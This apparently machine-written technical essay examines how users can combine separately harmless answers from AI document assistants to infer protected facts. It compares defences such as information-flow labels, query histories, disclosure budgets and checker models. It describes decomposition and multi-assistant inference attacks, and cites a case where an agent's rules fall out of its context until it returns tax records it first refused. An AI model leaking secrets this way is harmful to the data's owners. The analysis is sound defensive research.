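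Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, prove a similar guarantee for FlowSeal, which protects a person's private records from outsiders who question that person's agent. Anything the agent derives from several records takes the least upper bound of their labels. Under the theorem, nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised destination unless a separate checking model wrongly approves it. In an attack where the outsider disguises a request for information as joint work on a shared page, FlowSeal reduced leakage from 52.2% to 0.5%. However, the theorem does not cover the Juniper answer, because that answer is not derived from a protected record.

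Some systems allow rules that do more than compare labels. Acme could write one that forbids combining these three documents, but it would again have to find the dangerous combination first. *SPA* (2026) points out that the guarantee under such rules depends on people writing each policy correctly and completely.

### Label creep

The same rule can also label a result too high. After an assistant reads the HIGH contract, its user might ask it to book a meeting room. The contract is still in the assistant's context, so the rule labels the booking HIGH, and the system may block it from a LOW calendar. This spread of labels from inputs that contributed nothing to the result is called label creep.

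*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains why language models make this worse. When a model receives data from several sources, nobody can yet tell reliably which of them shaped the output, so a cautious system has to attach all their labels to it. Eventually everything has every label, which makes the labels useless. In *APPA* (2026), each label includes a set of authorised readers that can shrink but never grow as the agent works.

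Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, estimated how much usefulness is lost this way. They used a simulator with no language model in it. In the main tests, a task consists of 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and the simulator divides the calls among several agents. Some calls return HIGH data, and an agent that receives any stays HIGH for the rest of the task. The measure is:

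utility loss = calls that introduce HIGH data or run at HIGH / all calls

If four of the 20 calls return HIGH data, the loss is at least 20%, because those four count themselves. Gregory and colleagues compared each arrangement of five agents with an ideal one, in which agents exchange data directly and only where the task requires it. With four sensitive calls, the extra loss was about:

- 5 percentage points in a star, where all messages pass through a central agent;
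- 4 points in a hierarchy;
- 3 points in a ring.

Five percentage points is one extra call in every 20. The star layout does worst because its central agent becomes HIGH when it forwards HIGH data, and then passes that label to agents that didn't need the data. Connecting every agent to every other did about as well as the ideal. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents also reduced the loss. Using more agents did too, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

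These figures measure how far labels spread. They do not measure failed tasks, because a call that runs at HIGH may still succeed. The extra loss also excludes the loss that remains under the ideal arrangement. No arrangement eliminated the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need declassification, a controlled way to lower labels.

Other researchers try to keep sensitive data away from the model that plans the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how FIDES and the earlier CaMeL do this with a second, isolated model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also lets the isolated model use tools, subject to the labels on what it has read. With policies enforced, its agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually flowed into an output and drops the labels of the rest. It removed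 significantly more label creep than six of the seven methods compared, and a policy that used its labels blocked all 34 attack calls in the test.

All of this work makes labels less restrictive, so it would not help with Juniper, where the label is already too low. All three documents contributed to the answer and all three are labeled LOW, so even a perfect tracing method would label the answer LOW. Somebody has to judge what the answer reveals before raising its label, just as they would before lowering a label safely, and no method for tracing sources supplies that judgement.

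### Two claims about agent authorisation

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, states the problem in general terms. A user's agents make authorised accesses to resources *d*₁, …, *d*ⱼ, and a function *f* combines them into a result *r*. Is the user authorised to see *r*? Tallam calls this "genuinely unsolved in the general case" and gives three reasons why agents make it harder than it was for databases:

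- *f* is a neural network whose behaviour nobody has formally specified.
- Agents may discover resources as they work, so nobody knows in advance which ones they will use.
- The user may not know which resources contributed to the result.

The first two reasons had counterparts in multilevel databases, where *f* was a human mind that nobody had specified and users chose their queries as they went along. A model is easier to examine than a person in one respect, because Acme can run it many times on the same documents. The third reason is new, because database users knew which queries they had made.

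Some of Tallam's evidence concerns other failures. One cited attack splits a request into harmless-looking parts and succeeded in 71% of tests across 14 business scenarios. It works in four ways, only one of which combines identifying details. Tallam also reports faults in a working business platform, including a session that failed to connect to its workspace and continued with wider access than it should have had. Acme could fix that permission failure by correcting the software.

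The claim is sound, and Binns reached the stronger conclusion that no general solution is possible for databases. Controlled query evaluation does protect a listed set of secrets, but under narrower assumptions. Tallam also proposes partial measures, such as recording which resources contributed to a result and limiting which ones may be combined. One monitor that tracks these dependencies raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%, but people had to write the policies.

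In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) accept the database principle that separately authorised accesses can together produce unauthorised knowledge. But they argue that query auditing and added noise "do not translate directly" to agents, because those methods assume a fixed set of data and statistical queries. They also rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements. The least satisfied requirement was limiting what an agent may learn in total. Two families, including information-flow control, offered partial help with it, and the other eight offered none.

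Their premise fits trackers and audit expert, but much of the old work was not statistical. Honeywell and MITRE kept histories of ordinary lookups, and Motro and colleagues counted rows. Researchers have also begun to adapt both methods. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several document assistants that use differential privacy, and one system, SEAL-Tag, that combines evidence across a series of queries to limit what the queries reveal together. But only two of the 56 defences in the survey address attackers who explore a collection through many queries or queries unknown in advance.

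Adding noise could protect Juniper's client, because the deduction fails without the travel claims and differential privacy limits how much any single document can affect the output. But noise would also hide the exact facts that users need to look up. So Surapani and colleagues are right about noise in practice, although the mathematics still applies. Their claim about auditing is weaker, and they mention query budgets as a possible direction.

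### How an assistant differs from a database

Documents have no schema, so a rule about the Juniper project has to recognise references to it in ordinary prose. A database query for Juniper's client has to identify the project somehow, but an assistant will understand "the job Ahmed keeps flying out for". *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a test of filters for confidential company information in which recall fell to 74.35% when users left out the project's name.

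The old research concerned clearances, but companies mostly enforce need-to-know, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that document assistants typically grant access according to a person's role. These permissions give each document a list of readers, and the least upper bound of several documents is the set of people on every list. Suppose finance staff and project managers may read the travel claims and the invoice calendar, while security staff and project managers may read the access list. Only project managers may then read an answer based on all three.

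This is stricter than a ranking of levels, in which combining LOW data with LOW data always produces LOW data. It would stop a project manager's assistant from emailing the answer to finance, but it would not keep the answer from the project manager, who is already on every list. The lists also don't record why someone is on them. A manager who is allowed to read travel claims in order to approve them has no evident need to know who is paying for Juniper.

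The clearest advantage an assistant has over a database is that it may write out the conclusion instead of leaving the user to deduce it. If the assistant writes "Juniper's client is Northgate", software can compare that sentence with a list of protected facts before the user sees it, regardless of which documents it came from. FlowSeal, a system by Shim and colleagues, uses a model as this kind of checker. The model receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and replies only "safe" or "blocked". Because it never sees the conversation, an outsider cannot easily persuade it to approve a leak. In their tests, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of the sensitive items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, while the best alternative completed 75.9%.

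Those tests involved agents with access to the protected records and outsiders who wanted those records. Acme would have to give the checker the HIGH contract so it could examine answers drawn from LOW documents. Whether the checker blocked an answer would then depend on HIGH data, so a block could reveal the client's name, as a refusal can in controlled query evaluation.

An assistant can also reveal a conclusion without writing it. In another of Shim and colleagues' attacks, an outsider makes a page of true and false records about someone and asks the assistant to tidy it. The assistant deletes the false records, which shows the outsider that the remaining ones are true. On live email and document services, this attack leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal, which checks document edits as well as messages.

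A LOW user who wants to know Juniper's client can avoid a check on answers altogether by asking three questions on different days:

1. When did Ahmed and Costa visit Juniper's client?
2. Which clients did Acme invoice on 4 March, 18 March and 15 April?
3. Which client sites do Ahmed and Costa have passes for?

The second answer is Northgate and Westmoor, and the third is Northgate and Eastvale. Each answer is accurate, LOW and useful for ordinary work, and none connects Juniper with Northgate. The user can make that connection by finding the name that appears in both the second and third answers. A checker that examines one answer at a time would approve all three, because the third reveals the connection only to someone who already has the other two.

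## Query-history controls for document assistants

An assistant can catch a user who asks the three Juniper questions on different days only if it takes account of what it has already told her. Most safeguards don't do this. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) reports that filters for attacks and leaks check each message in isolation, so someone can piece together an organisation chart or the layout of a database by asking hundreds of harmless questions. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) reports the same weakness in assistants that query databases. In its example, an attacker asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North, which has only one taxpayer. The difference is that person's tax, just as two permitted salary totals revealed what Dodd earned.

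### A on Monday, B on Wednesday, C on Friday

A control that remembers earlier answers needs four parts:

1. A list of protected facts, with the pieces of information that together reveal each one.
2. A record of the pieces each user has received.
3. A test, before each answer, of whether the answer and the record together complete a protected fact.
4. A response if they do. The assistant can refuse, give a less specific answer or send the question to a reviewer.

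Controlled query evaluation has the same parts, but its log contains logical statements instead of prose.

For Juniper, let A be the dates when Ahmed and Costa visited the client, B the clients that Acme invoiced the day after each visit, and C the client sites that the two men have passes for. Acme has listed A, B and C as a combination that reveals Juniper's client.

On Monday a LOW user asks about Juniper's travel and receives A. On Wednesday she asks about invoices and receives B. She can now narrow the client down to Northgate or Westmoor, so a cautious company might have withheld B. Acme's control releases B because the combination is not yet complete.

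On Friday she asks for C. Her record contains A and B, so the test fails and the control has three options:

- **Refuse.** She does not learn which sites the men can enter, even if she only wants to renew their passes.
- **Generalise.** The assistant says that they have passes for two client sites. This leaves both Northgate and Westmoor possible, but it doesn't help someone who needs the names.
- **Send the question to a reviewer.** Someone with a HIGH clearance asks what she needs. If it is only the date when the passes expire, the reviewer can release that.

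If she had asked for C on Monday, she would have received it and been refused the visit dates or the invoices instead. The control withholds whichever piece she asks for last, which may be the one she needs most.

She is also authorised to read all three documents, so if the control covers only the assistant, she can open the site access list herself. To prevent this, Acme would have to apply the same record to its document store and block a LOW file for anyone who has read the other two. That resembles the Brewer–Nash policy. Employees would probably struggle to understand why they can no longer open a file they opened last month.

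### Recording documents or facts

The control can record either the documents that the assistant retrieved for a user or the facts that it stated to her. The two records can disagree:

| Event | Record of documents | Record of facts |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieves the invoice calendar but uses it only to say who approves invoices | Counts B, although the user never saw it | Counts nothing |
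| The assistant finds the same invoice dates in a finance newsletter | Misses B, unless someone has listed the newsletter | Counts B |
| The assistant says that the visits were "a fortnight apart in March, with another in mid-April" | Counts A | May miss A because of the wording |

A record of documents is easy to keep accurately, but it blocks people who have learned nothing sensitive. It is safer than a record of facts if the assistant links to its sources, because the user may click a link and read the rest of the document. A record of facts is more precise, but a model has to recognise each fact in ordinary prose.

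*SEAL-Tag* (Xie, Li and Cheng, 2026) describes a way to do this for personal details. The model drafts an answer, then fills in a table of the personal details involved. For each detail, the table records whether it appears in the answer, the question or the retrieved text, and which passage it came from. A separate program uses the table to decide whether to release the answer, mask part of it or refuse.

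Xie and colleagues considered users who ask about patients in one zip code and later about patients born in 1980, until only one patient fits. They report that their system reduced leakage to adaptive attackers more than eightfold with little extra delay. That result covers attempts to extract personal details in general, so it does not show how well the system would stop someone who collects pieces over a week. To protect Juniper's client, the table would also need to treat an invoice date as sensitive, and the model might still omit an entry.

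### Dividing the questions between two users

Suppose the user stops after A and B, and a colleague asks for C. Neither person's query history contains all three, so the assistant answers both of them. They can then work out the client by sharing their answers.

If Acme keeps one query history for all LOW users, as MITRE's processor did, the colleague's request fails, but an innocent request from the security desk to look up the passes might fail too. In a large company, LOW users will soon have requested two of the three pieces between them, and the third becomes unavailable to every LOW user. This has the same effect as labelling that piece HIGH, except that the choice of piece is left to chance.

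A rule for pairs of users would be a little more flexible. If no two users may hold A, B and C between them, three people can each receive one piece, and all three would have to share their pieces to identify the client. However, once one person has both A and B, nobody else may have C.

Acme could also keep one record for each team, assuming that people mostly talk to their immediate colleagues. This would not restrict the security desk unless its staff had read about Juniper's visits and invoices, but it would miss two friends in different teams who combined what they had read. None of these rules can detect whether two people have actually spoken.

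### An experiment with secrets split between assistants

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested several defences against an attacker who collects harmless answers from different assistants. Each assistant has its own table, such as one linking employee numbers to names. No table contains the secret, but the attacker can infer it by combining several.

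In one example, an attacker wants to know who took company-funded flights to Honolulu and already has a list of employee numbers and flights. It asks one assistant how the flights were paid for, another for names and departments, and a third for travel approvals. Unless the assistants have a strong defence, the attacker identifies Jane Smith of Marketing, who used a company voucher.

The study's 119 scenarios include both harmless and sensitive conclusions. The harmless conclusions also require answers from several assistants, so a defence that refuses everything does badly. The attacker is always Qwen3-32B, and the researchers give it a correct plan of what to ask and which assistants to ask. The leak rates are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker would achieve without help.

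Patil and colleagues compared six defences:

- **Plain reasoning.** The assistant thinks step by step, using only its own table.
- **List.** It also knows which combinations are sensitive.
- **List and history.** It also sees the earlier questions.
- **Modelling aims.** It also estimates what the questioner knows and is trying to find out.
- **Repeated votes.** One assistant votes several times on whether to answer, and a single vote to block is enough.
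- **Pooled histories.** The assistants share their records of questions and answers, and all of them vote. Again, one vote to block is enough.

In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed to infer the secret. The second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the questioner reached the right conclusion.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
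|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| List | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| List and history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Modelling aims | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Repeated votes | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Pooled histories | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

(The paper's abstract says that reasoning alone blocked about 39%. In the detailed results, that figure belongs to Gemini with both the list and the history.)

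With plain reasoning, Qwen3-32B leaked 68.9% of the secrets and allowed 68.9% of the harmless conclusions. Gemini's rate was 65.9% for both. Overall, these assistants did not distinguish harmful combinations from harmless ones, which is unsurprising because they had no list of what to protect. GPT-5 leaked only 29.5% of the secrets under the same conditions.

The effect of adding a history depended on the model. GPT-5's protection of secrets rose from 75.9% to 92.1%, with almost no loss of harmless conclusions. Gemini gained about five percentage points and Qwen3-32B lost six. Patil and colleagues' printed prompt for this defence may be partly responsible, since its instructions are to answer or to ask another agent, and it does not mention refusing. The prompt for modelling aims is much more direct, with an instruction to judge whether the questions so far are an attempt to collect most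 or all of a sensitive combination.

Compared with plain reasoning, modelling aims protected far more secrets on the two weaker models, but the share of harmless conclusions allowed fell by 12 points on Qwen3-32B and 13 on Gemini. On GPT-5 it fell by only two. Pooled histories protected slightly fewer secrets than modelling aims on all three models and allowed more harmless conclusions. On Gemini, pooled histories protected the secret and allowed the harmless conclusion in 61.8% of pairs. This was the best result in the study, but the defence still failed on at least one of the two in more than a third of pairs.

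Refusals did not cause some of those failures. About a third of the harmless conclusions failed even under plain reasoning, and a secret also counts as protected if the attacker makes a mistake. The percentages describe whole scenarios, so they don't measure how often an ordinary question would be refused.

The main limitation for Acme is that every defence except plain reasoning starts with a list of the sensitive combinations. The assistants also hold tidy tables with matching employee numbers, and every question comes from one identifiable agent. Pooling the histories therefore stops one questioner from going to several assistants, but it does not address several questioners who share what they learn.

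### Disclosure budgets and their cost

Few other systems track what a user has learned in total. Xu and colleagues surveyed 64 attacks, 31 of which work across many questions or across queries unknown in advance, and found only two defences against attacks of this kind. One is SEAL-Tag. The other, DP-SynRAG, keeps no history. It uses differential privacy to create an artificial copy of the documents once, then answers from that copy. Further questions can reveal nothing about the originals beyond what the copy contains, but the copy cannot reliably preserve the exact facts that Acme's staff look up.

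A disclosure budget is another possibility. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PlanTwin*, use one to limit what a cloud model learns about a company's private files while it plans work on them. Software on the company's own computers describes each file in general terms and charges for every detail. Let *B* be the total charge so far for a file, Δ the charge for the new details and τ the file's limit. The software releases the details only if:

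*B* + Δ ≤ τ

Disclosing a file's type to the cloud model adds 0.5 to a running total, disclosing its role (such as "authentication module") adds 2, and disclosing a link to another file adds 3. If the limit were 5, the model could receive the type and role, which add up to 2.5, but not a link as well, because that would bring the total to 5.5. A repeated request for a detail the model already has adds nothing.

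Yu and colleagues count details together because an adversary can combine them to identify a file. Given 15 candidate files, an adversary who guessed at random picked the right one 6.6% of the time. Knowing the file's type raised this to 33.5%, knowing its type and role to 78.6%, and knowing all the details to 94.1%.

The check took less than a millisecond. In a test of 58 tasks, with budgets that carried over from one task to the next, the average quality of the plans fell only slightly, from 0.773 to 0.767 on a scale from 0 to 1. But quality on coding tasks fell from 0.753 to 0.520, because those tasks repeatedly used the same files. The average hid this loss because some other kinds of task improved. By the end, the tasks in all ten subject areas had used up their budgets, and the software had excluded eight objects completely.

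An employee who works on one project for months is more like the coding tasks than the average. Per-file budgets would also not protect Juniper's client, because the travel claims, invoice calendar and access list could each stay within its limit. Acme would need a budget for the protected fact itself, much as Motro and colleagues counted rows towards each secret.

### Refusals that give something away

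On Friday, the assistant could explain that it can't list the passes because they would reveal Juniper's client. But that would tell the user exactly which information she lacks, and she could ask for it at the security desk. A refusal without a reason would reveal less, but it would frustrate someone with an innocent purpose.

As in controlled query evaluation, even a refusal without an explanation can reveal information. If the control refuses only when the access list would leave a single client, the user can infer from a refusal that the list would leave only one. The control can avoid this leak by refusing C to anyone who holds A and B, regardless of what the list contains.

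That rule still reveals that the combination is sensitive, unless Acme applies it to every project, which would block many harmless answers. Sending questions to a reviewer has a similar problem, because a delay can be as informative as a refusal. If Acme also sent some harmless questions for review, a delay would reveal less, but the reviewers would have more work.

Patil and colleagues' attacker followed a fixed plan, so their results do not show what a person could learn by using an assistant's refusals to choose the next question.

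### Keeping the record complete

The query record should be stored outside the model. *Data Agents Under Attack* describes how query results in a long session can push the rules out of the limited text that a model can take into account, so that an agent that at first refused to show individual tax records eventually returns them. A separate program that stores the list and the record does not lose them in this way.

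Letting the model see the whole conversation is not enough either. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) tested how much training data older models such as GPT-J-6B disclosed over ten turns while retrieving documents. Keeping the conversation in the model's input increased the disclosure 3.6 to 4.9 times, compared with clearing it after each turn. Training data is a different kind of secret, and newer models may behave differently. Still, an assistant that has Monday's and Wednesday's answers in its input on Friday can combine A, B and C for the user.

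The record also has to identify the person who made each request. Many data agents send every request through one shared account, which hides the user's identity from the database. If Acme's assistant hands parts of a task to other agents, each with its own memory, the control has to add up what all of them disclose to the same employee. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that people should be able to trace every important action an agent takes to the human who authorised it.

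A query history can also miss answers that people copy elsewhere. If the user pastes the visit dates into a shared project note, a colleague can learn A from the note without asking about travel. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* points out that files, database rows and other shared storage accumulate information in this way, often with no record of its source.

Acme could tag each answer with the pieces it contains and copy the tags whenever software copies the text. Combining a note tagged A and B with one tagged C would produce a note with all three tags, so the control could detect the complete set. Security levels cannot do this, because LOW combined with LOW is still LOW. But the tags are lost if someone retypes the dates or mentions them in a meeting.

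The control protects only the combinations on its list. If Ahmed's hotel bills also show which town he visited, a user might identify Northgate from those and one other document, and the control would allow every answer. Testing the collection with a language model beforehand may reveal such combinations, but new documents can create others.

### The record as a secret of its own

Acme's list of protected combinations needs a HIGH label, like any report on how to deduce a secret. The log of answers may need one too. If it stores the full text, anyone who can read it can see A, B and C together. Storing only the questions may not be safe either, since Gurung and colleagues showed that an observer could infer a company's private facts from an agent's web searches alone.

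Removing names from the log only partly protects privacy. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes tests for the records that AI agents produce as they work, including whether a reader can pick out the right customer from 32 candidates and whether a reader can tell that two records concern the same customer. Replacing each name with a fixed code might stop a reader from doing the first but not the second. A query-history control cannot fully prevent such linking, because it has to link Friday's request for C to the person who received A on Monday.

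The record also lets a company monitor its employees through the assistant. Someone's questions may show that she is looking for another job, checking the rules on sick leave or preparing a complaint about her manager. Patil and colleagues' prompt for modelling aims goes further by having the model state whether the questioner has "adversarial intent" and name a suspected goal. That label is useful for a simulated attacker in an experiment, but in a company log it is a written accusation against an employee, and it will often be wrong. Suppose 1,000 people use the assistant, two of them try to piece together a secret, and the control flags 90% of people who try and 5% of people who don't. It will flag about 52 people, of whom about 50 have done nothing wrong.

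Acme can reduce these risks by recording only the pieces on its list. The log would show that the user has A and B, but nothing about sick leave. Acme could delete those entries once Juniper's client is public, instead of after an arbitrary number of days. It could also show employees their own entries, if these do not reveal which combinations are sensitive. The control would only need to report that an answer would complete a combination, without guessing at anyone's motives. But if Acme later discovers that the hotel bills also reveal the client, it cannot use this smaller log to find out who has already seen them.
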